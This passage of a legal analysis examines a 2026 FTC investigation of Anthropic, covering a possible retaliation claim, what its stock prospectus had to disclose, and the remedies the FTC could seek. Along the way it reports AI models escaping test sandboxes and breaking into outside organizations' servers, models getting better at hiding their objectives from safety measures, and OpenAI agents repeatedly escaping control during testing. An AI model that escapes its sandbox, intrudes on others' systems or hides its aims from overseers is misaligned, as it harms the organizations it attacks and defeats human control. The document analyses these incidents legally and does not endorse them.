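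In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a CID. It demanded, among other things, every study the group had conducted or sponsored on advertising on digital platforms, the data and code needed to reproduce those studies, and the group's regular financial statements and budgets (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Media Matters sued in June, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism.

That August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters. She found that Media Matters would probably prove "retaliatory animus" (MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*). The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend her order during its appeal, but in October two of the three judges refused, stressing the "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts" of the case (MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). Judge Justin Walker dissented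 and called the evidence of retaliation "sparse" (Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*).

The lawsuit was unusual because Media Matters didn't wait for the FTC to take it to court. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation wrote that it is "almost unheard of" for a federal judge to block an agency's demand at that stage. The appeals judges allowed it because, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explained, earlier D.C. Circuit decisions let courts hear some First Amendment challenges early.

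In spring 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center in another subpoena dispute, and Media Matters argued that the decision supported its right to sue early (Dreid (2026), in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). Media Matters has since announced a "complete and total victory" over the FTC. This would help other companies more if the case ended with a final appeals ruling on retaliation, which would bind trial judges in Washington, than if the FTC dropped its demand. The 2025 rulings were preliminary, but they show which facts persuaded the judges.

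Others besides Media Matters have made this complaint about Ferguson's FTC. According to Techdirt, a federal court found in May 2026 that the agency's investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the group the following month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has also challenged an FTC investigation. At a hearing in October, appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm the agency had caused it (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

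### Whether Anthropic could prove retaliation

Anthropic has not publicly accused the FTC of retaliation. If it did, it would have to prove three things, which the D.C. Circuit set out in *Aref v. Lynch* (2016):

- The First Amendment protected what the company said or did.
- The government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
- The company's speech caused the government's response.

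Anthropic would have little trouble showing that it engaged in protected speech. It publicly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed SB 53, a weaker bill that became law. Companies have a right to engage in ordinary political advocacy like this. The FTC would reply that it is investigating break-ins and marketing, and that the First Amendment protects neither hacking nor misleading advertisements. That reply is about the cause of the investigation, and the advocacy would still be protected.

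Deterrence is harder to prove. Media Matters, a nonprofit, said that the FTC's demand disrupted its work and made outside groups wary of dealing with it. Anthropic reported $16.29 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 and can afford excellent lawyers. It also told investors that it would keep up its political advocacy, and Amodei proposed a new AI law in November, a month after the testimony demands. The legal test is how an ordinary speaker would react, so Anthropic could win without having fallen silent, though a judge would notice its continued advocacy.

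The executives might have a better argument than the company that the FTC's demand deters speech. Someone who has to testify under oath for a day, with a personal lawyer and some risk of becoming a defendant, could reasonably decide to stop giving interviews about AI policy. The argument would be much stronger if the FTC chose witnesses who had publicly supported regulation instead of colleagues who knew more about the incidents.

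The main difficulty is proving causation. Media Matters could cite Ferguson's own statements about the kind of conduct he wanted to investigate and show that he had hired its critics. Anthropic can cite hostile remarks from Trump and Hegseth, but neither of them issues FTC demands. Ferguson's closest equivalent is his September complaint that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into supporting new rules. That complaint criticizes political speech, and Anthropic is an obvious example of what he had in mind. But he was speaking about the industry, and he proposed enforcing existing law against everyone.

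The FTC also has a much better innocent explanation than it had in the Media Matters case. As Reason pointed out, the agency has no authority to regulate nonprofits, so its interest in Media Matters looked strange from the start. Anthropic is a business that sells products to millions of consumers, and it admitted that its models had attacked real organizations. The FTC would say it would have sent the same demands to a company that had never expressed an opinion about regulation. The demand it sent to OpenAI is good evidence for that, but not perfect evidence, because OpenAI has political opinions too.

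Anthropic's best case might therefore be narrower. It could accept that the FTC had good reason to investigate the break-ins but argue that retaliation explained a particular decision, such as announcing the testimony demands on the day of the prospectus or asking for files that had nothing to do with consumers. A court could then block the retaliatory part and let the rest of the investigation continue.

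Where Anthropic sued would also matter. In *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that Twitter had sued too early over a demand from Texas's attorney general, because he could not enforce it without a judge. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling may have weakened that decision, but Anthropic would still be safer suing in Washington, D.C., where Media Matters won.

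### The evidence that would settle it

The FTC's document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI would be the most useful evidence. If they differed only in the names of the models and incidents, it would be hard to argue that the FTC had treated Anthropic unfairly in October. If only Anthropic's asked for lobbying plans, political donations or conversations with journalists, the investigation would look much more like the one Media Matters faced. The four categories that Curi reported don't include anything of that kind.

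A list of the people who received testimony demands would also help show whether the FTC singled out Anthropic. If the FTC called eight executives from Anthropic and eight from OpenAI, the focus on Anthropic on October 26 would only reflect which demands happened to be publicized. If it called eight Anthropic executives and one junior engineer from OpenAI, it would need to explain the difference, especially since OpenAI's models carried out the most serious attack.

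Internal records could show when and why the FTC opened the investigation. A July staff memo recommending an investigation of both companies over the break-ins would badly weaken a claim of retaliation. A message from the White House or the Pentagon asking Ferguson to do something about Amodei would nearly prove retaliation. Such a message would be especially damaging to the FTC if it dated from before July, because the agency could not then say that the break-ins had prompted the request.

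Anthropic would have trouble getting these records. Courts are reluctant to let people search the government's files for evidence of bad motives, and in selective prosecution cases the Supreme Court requires some evidence of unequal treatment before allowing such a search. Anthropic has its own demand but would need OpenAI's to compare the two. The companies compete fiercely and might not want to share their demands, but they could do so through their lawyers, and OpenAI might also want to know how they compare.

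How the investigation ends may be a fairer test of whether the FTC singled out Anthropic than how it began. If the FTC settles with OpenAI on easy terms and sues Anthropic over less serious incidents, Anthropic will have the closely comparable case it now lacks. It would still have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as that OpenAI cooperated sooner or that Anthropic made bolder claims to its customers.

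## What Anthropic had to tell investors during its stock offering

Anthropic disclosed the FTC's demand for documents in the prospectus it published on October 26. The FTC sent its demands for testimony the same day, probably too late for that version to include them. Coverage of later versions does not make clear whether Anthropic added the testimony demands before it sold its shares.

### From the confidential draft to the first trade

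A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it can begin by confidentially submitting a draft of its registration statement, the S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had done so. This was more than seven weeks before it discovered the first of its models' break-ins, so it must have added its accounts of the break-ins and the FTC investigation while revising the draft.

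| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft |
| October 26 | It publishes the S-1, with the price and number of shares left blank |
| November 2 | It amends the S-1, still without a price |
| November 10 | It proposes to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 and begins its road show |
| November 18 | The SEC declares the registration effective, and Anthropic sets the price at $83 |
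| November 19 | Trading begins on Nasdaq |
| November 20 | The sale closes |

According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that starts with a confidential draft must publish the S-1 and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, a series of presentations to possible investors. This gives investors time to read the documents before the presentations begin. Anthropic launched its road show on November 10, 15 days after the public filing (Anthropic, 2026).

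Anthropic's road show, its formal presentations to investors, began two weeks after October 26, the day Curi said the company pitched investors. Anthropic may have privately sounded out some large institutions by then, as the SEC allows. Unless the FTC extended it, the deadline for challenging the testimony demands was November 16, during the road show and two days before Anthropic set the price.

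The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus when it declares a registration effective. Anthropic had to state on the cover of the S-1 that no regulator had approved the shares or judged the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

### Why Anthropic said so little in public

Until a company publicly files its S-1, it generally can't offer its shares to the public. Between the filing and the day the registration takes effect, it can make oral offers, but its written offers must follow the SEC's rules for prospectuses. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, and publicity that builds interest in the shares can count as one.

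The June 1 announcement shows how careful companies are about what they say before an offering. Anthropic published it under Rule 135, which permits a short notice of a planned offering. The announcement did not describe the business or name any banks, and about a third of it was a statement that it was not an offer.

Google had trouble with these rules in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with its founders shortly before its shares went on sale. Google then added the whole interview to its prospectus. The SEC can also delay an offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back if a company made an illegal offer.

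If Anthropic had said in October that it expected the FTC to find nothing wrong, it could have looked like it was trying to reassure buyers with statements made outside the prospectus. Its silence about the document demands is therefore weak evidence of what it thought of them. The one comment Curi reported, about costs and changes to model design, probably came from the S-1.

But the rules allowed some public statements. Anthropic published a detailed report on its models' behavior on October 9 and answered questions about the Georgia incident on October 25. OpenAI had also confidentially filed for an offering, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, yet it still made a bland one-sentence comment about engaging with the FTC.

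### What counts as material

Securities law mostly concerns material facts. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court added that the fact must significantly change the "total mix" of available information, so a fact that investors already know usually isn't material.

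A company often has to decide whether to disclose an event before it knows whether the event will happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned secret merger talks, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the probability of the event against its likely size. Either a small chance of an enormous loss or a likely loss of moderate size can therefore be material.

The FTC also uses the word "material", but for facts that would affect a customer's choice, so a fact can be material under one test and not the other. For example, Anthropic can train on flagged chats even after a user opts out. That may matter a great deal to a user who discusses an illness with Claude, but it may matter to an investor only if it could lead to lawsuits or drive customers away.

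### Legal proceedings and risk factors

A prospectus must describe material legal proceedings, including any that the company knows a government agency is contemplating. An investigation by itself often doesn't count as a legal proceeding. In *Richman v. Goldman Sachs* (2012), a federal judge in New York held that this rule had not required Goldman to disclose that SEC staff intended to recommend charges against it. The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic was at a much earlier stage, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that the inquiry was not yet a legal proceeding.

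Anthropic also had to list risk factors, the material reasons its shares might be a risky investment. This requirement is broader and covers an investigation that could force the company to redesign its product. According to Nolan, Anthropic's risk factors take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. They include its warning about political targeting.

A risk factor can mislead investors if the company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet had told them that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had learned that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' data. Similarly, once the FTC had sent Anthropic a 50-page demand, the company could not safely have warned that regulators "might" investigate it.

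### Who can sue over a misleading prospectus

Investors who bought shares issued under a registration statement can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless.

The chief executive and most of the directors must sign the registration statement. They can be personally liable for inaccuracies in it, and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but all of them have a defense if they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate.

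An investor who bought a share at the $83 offering price and sold it for $60 after a hidden problem came to light could claim up to $23. Someone who paid $97 on the first day of trading and also sold at $60 could claim no more than that, because the law doesn't count anything paid above the offering price. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares, so the theoretical maximum in this example would be about $26 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that part of the price drop had other causes.

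Investors must sue within one year of when they discovered the problem, or should have, and generally within three years of the offering. That leaves time for the FTC's work to affect investor lawsuits. The agency sued Amazon a year after demanding testimony from its executives. If it sued Anthropic after a similar delay, the complaint would come in late 2027, well before the three-year limit in November 2029.

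An FTC lawsuit would not by itself show that the prospectus was misleading. Anthropic told investors about the investigation, and they can't easily complain that a risk they knew about came true. They would need to point to something else that was true on November 18 and that Anthropic left out, such as a serious break-in it had already found.

### What Anthropic disclosed about the FTC

In the S-1, Anthropic told investors that the FTC had sent it a civil investigative demand in October. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, listed the subjects:

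- consumer protection
- privacy
- data protection
- product safety and security

Until then, the only detailed public description of the demand had come from an anonymous source who spoke to Axios. The S-1 is better evidence because Anthropic could be liable for errors in it. It supports the anonymous account on privacy and security. Neither Almazora nor Curi reported that Anthropic mentioned marketing materials in the S-1, but "consumer protection" is broad enough to include them.

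Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The warning about design changes is more unusual. Almost any company under investigation expects legal bills, but a requirement to redesign Claude could affect nearly everything Anthropic sells. The company did not specify the changes. The FTC might, for example, require Claude to ask for permission before it submits forms or spends money.

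According to Almazora, Anthropic also warned that customers and others could sue it for negligence, defective products or failure to warn, and that courts had not decided whether an AI system is a product or a service. The distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can often be liable even if it was careful, while a service provider is usually liable only if it was negligent. Any evidence of careless testing that the FTC published could help people who sue for negligence.

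### Whether later versions mentioned the testimony demands

Anthropic could have added the testimony demands to the November 2 amendment, the November 10 amendment or the final prospectus. Press coverage focused mostly on the price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026) covered the blank price range in the November 2 amendment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) drew only on the cover and offering summary of the November 10 amendment. Neither article reports whether Anthropic disclosed the demands.

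Anthropic probably added a sentence about the testimony demands. It had more than three weeks, the change would have taken almost no effort, and its lawyers had the Alphabet case as a warning. Almazora noted that the risk factors had already grown longer than in the confidential version Reuters saw, so the lawyers were evidently willing to add to them.

If Anthropic left the demands out, an investor would have a weak claim over the omission. Axios had reported them on October 26, so they were part of the total mix of information when Anthropic set its offering price. They were also a predictable next step in an investigation that the S-1 described. The omission would be more serious if the FTC had told Anthropic something that wasn't public, such as that the agency's staff planned to recommend a lawsuit against the company or one of its executives.

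### A hypothetical fine and a hypothetical restriction

The following hypothetical example uses invented probabilities to show how an investor might weigh the chance of an outcome against its size.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic has to pay a one-time fine of $5 billion, the amount Facebook agreed to pay in 2019, and a separate 10% chance that the FTC restricts Claude's design for 20 years, which makes Claude less convenient and reduces Anthropic's revenue by 5%. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so the restriction would cost it $3.4 billion a year in revenue.

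| | One-time fine | Design restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if it happens | $5 billion | $68 billion over 20 years |
| Chance | 10% | 10% |
| Cost multiplied by chance | $0.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Cost per share, with 13 billion shares | About 4 cents | About 52 cents |

Anthropic could easily afford the fine. Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that the company had about $131 billion on hand before the offering. The fine would take about 4% of that cash and equal less than a month's revenue. The restriction would cost more than the fine within 18 months and would continue for another 18 years.

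These figures overstate the difference for two reasons. Money lost in 2045 matters less than money lost now, and Anthropic would lose less profit than revenue, because a company with fewer sales spends less on serving customers. If investors discount future losses by 10% a year and Anthropic saves 50 cents for every dollar of lost revenue, the cost of the restriction falls to about $14 billion, which is still almost three times the fine.

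However, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company might not be able to cut its spending much if sales fell. Its third-quarter revenue was also more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so losing 5% of its business would be a much larger loss. But Anthropic would lose fewer customers if a restriction applied to every AI company, and a restriction that made Claude more trustworthy might attract some.

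Even the larger expected loss in the table, 52 cents, is about 0.6% of the $83 share price, and some investors might reasonably ignore it. But judges and the SEC don't judge materiality by arithmetic alone. Even if the expected loss was small, an investor might want to know that a regulator could change the company's main product.

### How investors responded

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78, and increased the number offered from 825 million to 980 million. Those shares raised about $81.3 billion. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale.

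Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares rose as much as 34% on the first day and closed at just over $97. She described the offering as the largest on record. Major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because of worries about AI.

The share price doesn't show whether investors thought the FTC investigation was harmless, because it reflects everything they knew about Anthropic, including its rapid growth. If they had subtracted $3 a share because of the investigation, the shares might have closed at $97 instead of $100, and nobody could have detected the discount from the price alone.

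The first-day rise is even weaker evidence about the investigation. Banks usually price new shares below what they expect investors to pay on the market, partly to reward those who commit to buying them in the offering. First-day gains in the high teens are about average for US offerings over the past few decades, so a 17% rise was fairly ordinary.

The original price range could also be used to argue that the FTC's demand hurt Anthropic's valuation. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reported that even the top of the range fell well short of the $2 trillion valuation that some people had suggested weeks earlier. The FTC had demanded testimony in the meantime, but AI stocks had also been falling, and the Milwaukee Sun mentioned rising interest rates and the public backlash against AI in the midterm elections.

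Even with a market price from October 26, the effect of the testimony demands would be difficult to isolate, because the news came out on the same day that Anthropic published its finances, its risk factors and its account of the document demand.

The buyers also had different reasons for investing. The technology companies in the private sale included chipmakers and cloud providers that do business with Anthropic, so they may have cared about more than the return on their shares. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Few of them are likely to have studied the FTC's powers.

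### Comparing testimony, marketing and the prospectus

The offering also gave the FTC a long document in which Anthropic described its own weaknesses. In its 2023 demand to OpenAI, according to the law firm FKKS, the agency asked for advertisements about what OpenAI's products could do, disclosures about their limitations and risks, and research into how consumers understood them. If the 2026 demand to Anthropic used similar language, it would cover the risk factors in the offering document.

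FTC staff could compare what Anthropic told customers with what it told investors on the same subject, and ask an executive to explain any difference under oath. For example, Anthropic tells the public it is building "steerable" AI. According to Nolan, it told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Staff could ask which test results led to that warning and whether Anthropic's marketing writers had seen them.

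A difference in tone between Anthropic's marketing and its prospectus would not prove much, because companies emphasize benefits in one and dangers in the other. Claude can be easier to direct than its competitors and still sometimes hide what it is doing. The FTC would have a better case if Anthropic had told customers that something never happened and told investors that it had.

Some statements in the S-1 are specific enough to check. Almazora reported that Anthropic told investors it had notified everyone affected by the four break-ins and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight. The FTC could ask an executive who looked for that evidence and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. If the testimony contradicted the S-1, the FTC could share it with the SEC, which enforces the rules on prospectuses.

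Anthropic also said that it had delayed training its next major model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft. FTC staff might compare this with what Anthropic's salespeople were telling business customers about security at the time. Anthropic would have a good answer if it wanted better protection only because the next model would be more valuable to thieves, but a worse one if its engineers had concluded that the existing protections were inadequate.

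A warning to investors from October 2026 shows what Anthropic knew by then, but an advertisement from 2025 may have been accurate when the company published it. Executives' testimony could establish when they first learned of a problem.

Telling investors about a problem doesn't excuse misleading customers about it. Almost nobody reads a 300-page prospectus before subscribing to a chatbot, so a warning there can't correct a false impression created by the sign-up page. The warning could also hurt Anthropic by showing that it explained the problem only to people buying shares.

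The lawyers who prepared the offering may have made the FTC's work easier. Banks normally ask a company for evidence behind the factual claims in its prospectus because they can be liable for errors, so Anthropic probably has files linking many of its safety statements to particular records and employees. Legal privilege would protect some of those files but not the underlying facts, which the FTC could ask an executive about directly.

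## What the FTC could order, and where its powers stop

If the FTC finds that Anthropic broke the law, the company is more likely to face restrictions on its conduct than a large fine. A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty, but an FTC order can govern how a company tests, designs and advertises its products for 20 years. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a known FTC order against it.

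### How the investigation could end

The FTC has no deadline for finishing an investigation. These cases give an idea of how long each ending can take.

| Ending | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| No announced result | OpenAI, from 2023 | More than three years so far |
| Closing letter | Morgan Stanley, 2015 | About seven months after the company disclosed a data theft |
| Consent order | Google, 2011 | Nearly 14 months from the launch of the product to a proposed settlement, then almost seven more to finalize it |
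| Administrative complaint | LabMD, 2013 | Nearly five years from the complaint to the appeals court's final ruling |
| Federal lawsuit | Amazon Prime, 2023 | 27 months of investigation, then 27 months in court before a settlement |

A closing letter tells a company that FTC staff have ended their investigation, but it doesn't clear the company, because the FTC reserves the right to act later. Staff sent one to Morgan Stanley after an employee copied clients' data, some of which later appeared online. They closed the case because the bank had sound policies, had misconfigured the access controls for only a narrow set of reports, and had fixed them promptly. Anthropic could ask for a closing letter too, since it also blamed a misconfiguration at first. But its test machines had internet access through several tests, and the company took months to notice.

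If FTC staff find a violation, the most likely outcome is a consent order. The company accepts the terms, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC takes public comments for 30 days before making the order final.

If a company refuses to settle, the FTC can file an administrative complaint or sue in federal court. An administrative case goes to a judge inside the agency, then to the commissioners, and only then to a federal appeals court. A federal judge can stop harmful conduct much sooner, but the FTC can seek an injunction in federal court only if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the Third Circuit threw out a case about conduct that had ended years earlier.

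That requirement makes a federal lawsuit over the break-ins a poor choice. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations, so the FTC would have to show that more break-ins were about to happen. A lawsuit over the privacy promise would be easier, because Anthropic still tells users that they have full control over training. The FTC could challenge either one through an administrative complaint, which can cover past conduct.

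### What became of the 2023 investigation of OpenAI

The FTC has announced no complaint, settlement or closing letter in its 2023 investigation of OpenAI. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the agency wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled privacy and data security, or had deceived people about "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". The second question was largely about ChatGPT making false statements about real people.

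The FTC may have quietly dropped the OpenAI case. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden, in case they burdened AI innovation too much. The plan also called for a review of old orders, and the FTC later canceled the Rytr order. The agency could also have moved its remaining questions for OpenAI into the 2026 investigation.

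Anthropic can take some comfort from this, because a long demand to a leading AI company evidently doesn't have to lead to any action. But the 2023 investigation began before any of OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers. Ferguson also inherited that investigation from Khan, while he started the current one himself and so has more reason to finish it.

### AMG Capital and the limits on refunds

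For decades the FTC recovered money for consumers by suing in federal court under the section of the FTC Act that authorizes injunctions. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), ruling unanimously that the section does not allow the FTC to seek money. In that case, a lower court had ordered Scott Tucker to pay about $1.27 billion because his companies had misled people about the cost of short-term loans.

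The FTC can still get refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act, but for an ordinary Section 5 violation it must first obtain a final administrative order and then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". It generally has to start the administrative case within three years of the conduct, so it has until about August 2028 to challenge the pop-up through which Anthropic first asked existing users to allow training.

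Section 19 covers injuries to businesses as well as consumers, so a company that spent money repairing its systems after a Claude model broke in could in theory receive compensation. But the FTC would struggle with the second step, because leaving test machines connected to the internet was careless but would be hard to call dishonest unless someone at Anthropic knew about the connection and concealed it.

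These limits apply when a court imposes the outcome. A company can agree to pay more in a settlement, perhaps to avoid years of litigation.

### When the FTC can impose penalties

A civil penalty is a fine paid to the government, not to injured customers. The FTC can seek one for a first offense if the company broke certain rules or statutes, such as those on children's data, or knew that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case. TechFreedom noted that the FTC's AI consumer cases had produced no such decision by March 2026.

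The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act might still expose an AI developer to penalties. It requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose all material terms before taking payment details. It was the basis for most of the money in the Amazon case, in which the company paid a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

In 2021 the FTC also used this statute against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service that had hidden the ways it stopped customers from using their tickets. The FTC could similarly argue that a chatbot company hid an important fact about its paid service. That argument would be weak for a break-in during a test, which isn't a term of anyone's subscription. It would be stronger for an undisclosed use of paying customers' chats, but Anthropic disclosed its exceptions in its privacy policy.

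### How an earlier order cost Facebook $5 billion

Facebook settled its first major FTC privacy case in November 2011. The agency alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook paid nothing but accepted a 20-year order, which became final in August 2012 and prohibited it from misleading people about their control over their data.

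In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The FTC investigated and alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, partly by misleading users about how much of their data their friends' apps could collect. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

The accusations in the two cases were similar, but Facebook was already under an order in the second. Anthropic's promise that users are "always in control" of training resembles the promises in Facebook's first case. If the FTC proved that promise deceptive, Anthropic might pay little or nothing, but it could owe billions if it accepted an order and then made a similar mistake.

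The FTC also imposed stricter terms in 2019, requiring Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board and Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was complying. He could face personal penalties for a false certification. Two of the five commissioners still voted against the settlement, arguing that Facebook could easily afford the fine and that the order did little to change how it made money.

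### What breaching an order could cost

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, a figure the FTC set in January 2025. When a company keeps disobeying an order, each day can count as a separate violation.

If Anthropic were under an order to report break-ins by its models within ten days, and it reported four of them each 30 days late, that would be 120 days of violations. The maximum penalty would be about $6.4 million, a negligible expense for Anthropic.

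Suppose the order prohibits misleading statements about training, and Anthropic emails such a statement to a million users. If each email counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is about $53 billion.

A judge is unlikely to impose that much. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), the Third Circuit agreed that each of the nearly 18 million letters the company had sent in breach of an order was a separate violation, but it upheld a penalty of only $1.75 million, about ten cents a letter. Judges consider factors including the harm, the company's good faith and its ability to pay. At ten cents an email, Anthropic would owe $100,000. Because the range of possible penalties is so wide, the amount in a settlement depends heavily on how badly each side wants to avoid a trial.

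### What an order could require

An FTC order can go somewhat further than banning the exact conduct that broke the law, but its terms must be reasonably related to the violation. If the FTC won a case about a misleading privacy switch, for example, it couldn't use that case to make Anthropic stop training new models.

The terms must also be clear enough for a court to tell whether the company has obeyed them. The LabMD order failed because it required a "reasonably designed" security program without saying what the program had to contain. The wording below is hypothetical.

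| Term | Wording a court could probably enforce | Wording a company could attack as vague |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every two years, an approved assessor checks the network isolation of all machines used for hacking tests | An assessor confirms that testing is safe |
| Incident reporting | Report within ten days whenever a model runs a command on an outside computer without permission | Promptly report serious incidents |
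| Limits on claims | State any exception to the training opt-out beside the promise of control | Do not exaggerate safety |
| Deletion | Delete the chats of users on an agreed list, and the models trained on them, by a set date | Delete everything that benefited from the data |
| Product design | Set the training switch to "off" until the user changes it | Make Claude trustworthy |

Audits and incident reports would address the main failure in the 2026 incidents, which was that the developers didn't know what their models were doing. An auditor could have found the open internet connection quickly. The usefulness of incident reports would depend on which events Anthropic had to report. If it had to report every attempt to leave a sandbox, the FTC would receive more reports than it could review. If it had to report only attempts that caused known damage, it might report nothing until a victim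 complained.

Limits on claims are the most common term and probably the easiest to enforce, since a judge can compare an advertisement with the evidence for it. They also do the least for safety, because a developer could comply by removing its safety claims and leaving its tests unchanged.

Deletion is precise but could be extremely expensive. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition software it had developed with customers' pictures. Everalbum had implied that it would use facial recognition only if customers turned it on, but it was on by default for many of them. Anthropic could delete improperly obtained chats, but it couldn't easily remove their influence from a trained model, so it might have to retrain the model without them. If those chats were a tiny part of the training data, a court could reasonably find this excessive. Anthropic might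 also have replaced the model by the time an order took effect.

Design rules work best for visible features such as buttons, default settings and requests for permission. The FTC could require Claude to ask before it spends money, then test whether it does. A rule that Claude must never take an unauthorized action would be clear, but Anthropic doesn't know how to guarantee that Claude would follow it. A better order would require specific precautions, such as blocking Claude's access to outside computers during hacking tests.

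An order from 2027 would run until 2047, and even a well-worded definition of an AI model could be obsolete long before then. The company can ask the FTC to change an outdated order, but it must obey the old terms in the meantime.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can often get money in cases where the FTC can't. The October 14 lawsuits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

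Those lawsuits are eight separate cases in eight state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia coordinated their filings, used the same outside lawyers and repeated long passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good reason, and give examples of ChatGPT encouraging suicide or violence and offering dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and cite the Hugging Face attack. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

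Most of this is ordinary consumer protection, but one of the states' requests is much more ambitious. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A judge would have trouble enforcing that requirement because researchers don't agree on how to measure alignment, and it is much vaguer than the one that led a court to vacate the LabMD order.

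Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). In September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". That is a fair criticism of regulation by lawsuit, because a ruling against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google.

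California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best preview of an FTC case about the safety incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16 (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines both kinds of theory available to the FTC. He alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing hacking models in a flawed environment, and that it misled people by promising strict control and constant oversight of those tests.

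Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He writes that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he can prove this, OpenAI will find it much harder to excuse the attack as a surprise. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, so the FTC may be having similar trouble.

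Anthropic is not a defendant in any of these state cases. But its models also got out of their test environments, and a ruling that careless testing is an unfair practice would give other states a reason to look at Anthropic. California's law has its own definition of unfairness, so the FTC couldn't simply adopt the ruling.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Only the government can enforce Section 5, so they sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws.

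Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building AI that matches human intelligence, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it
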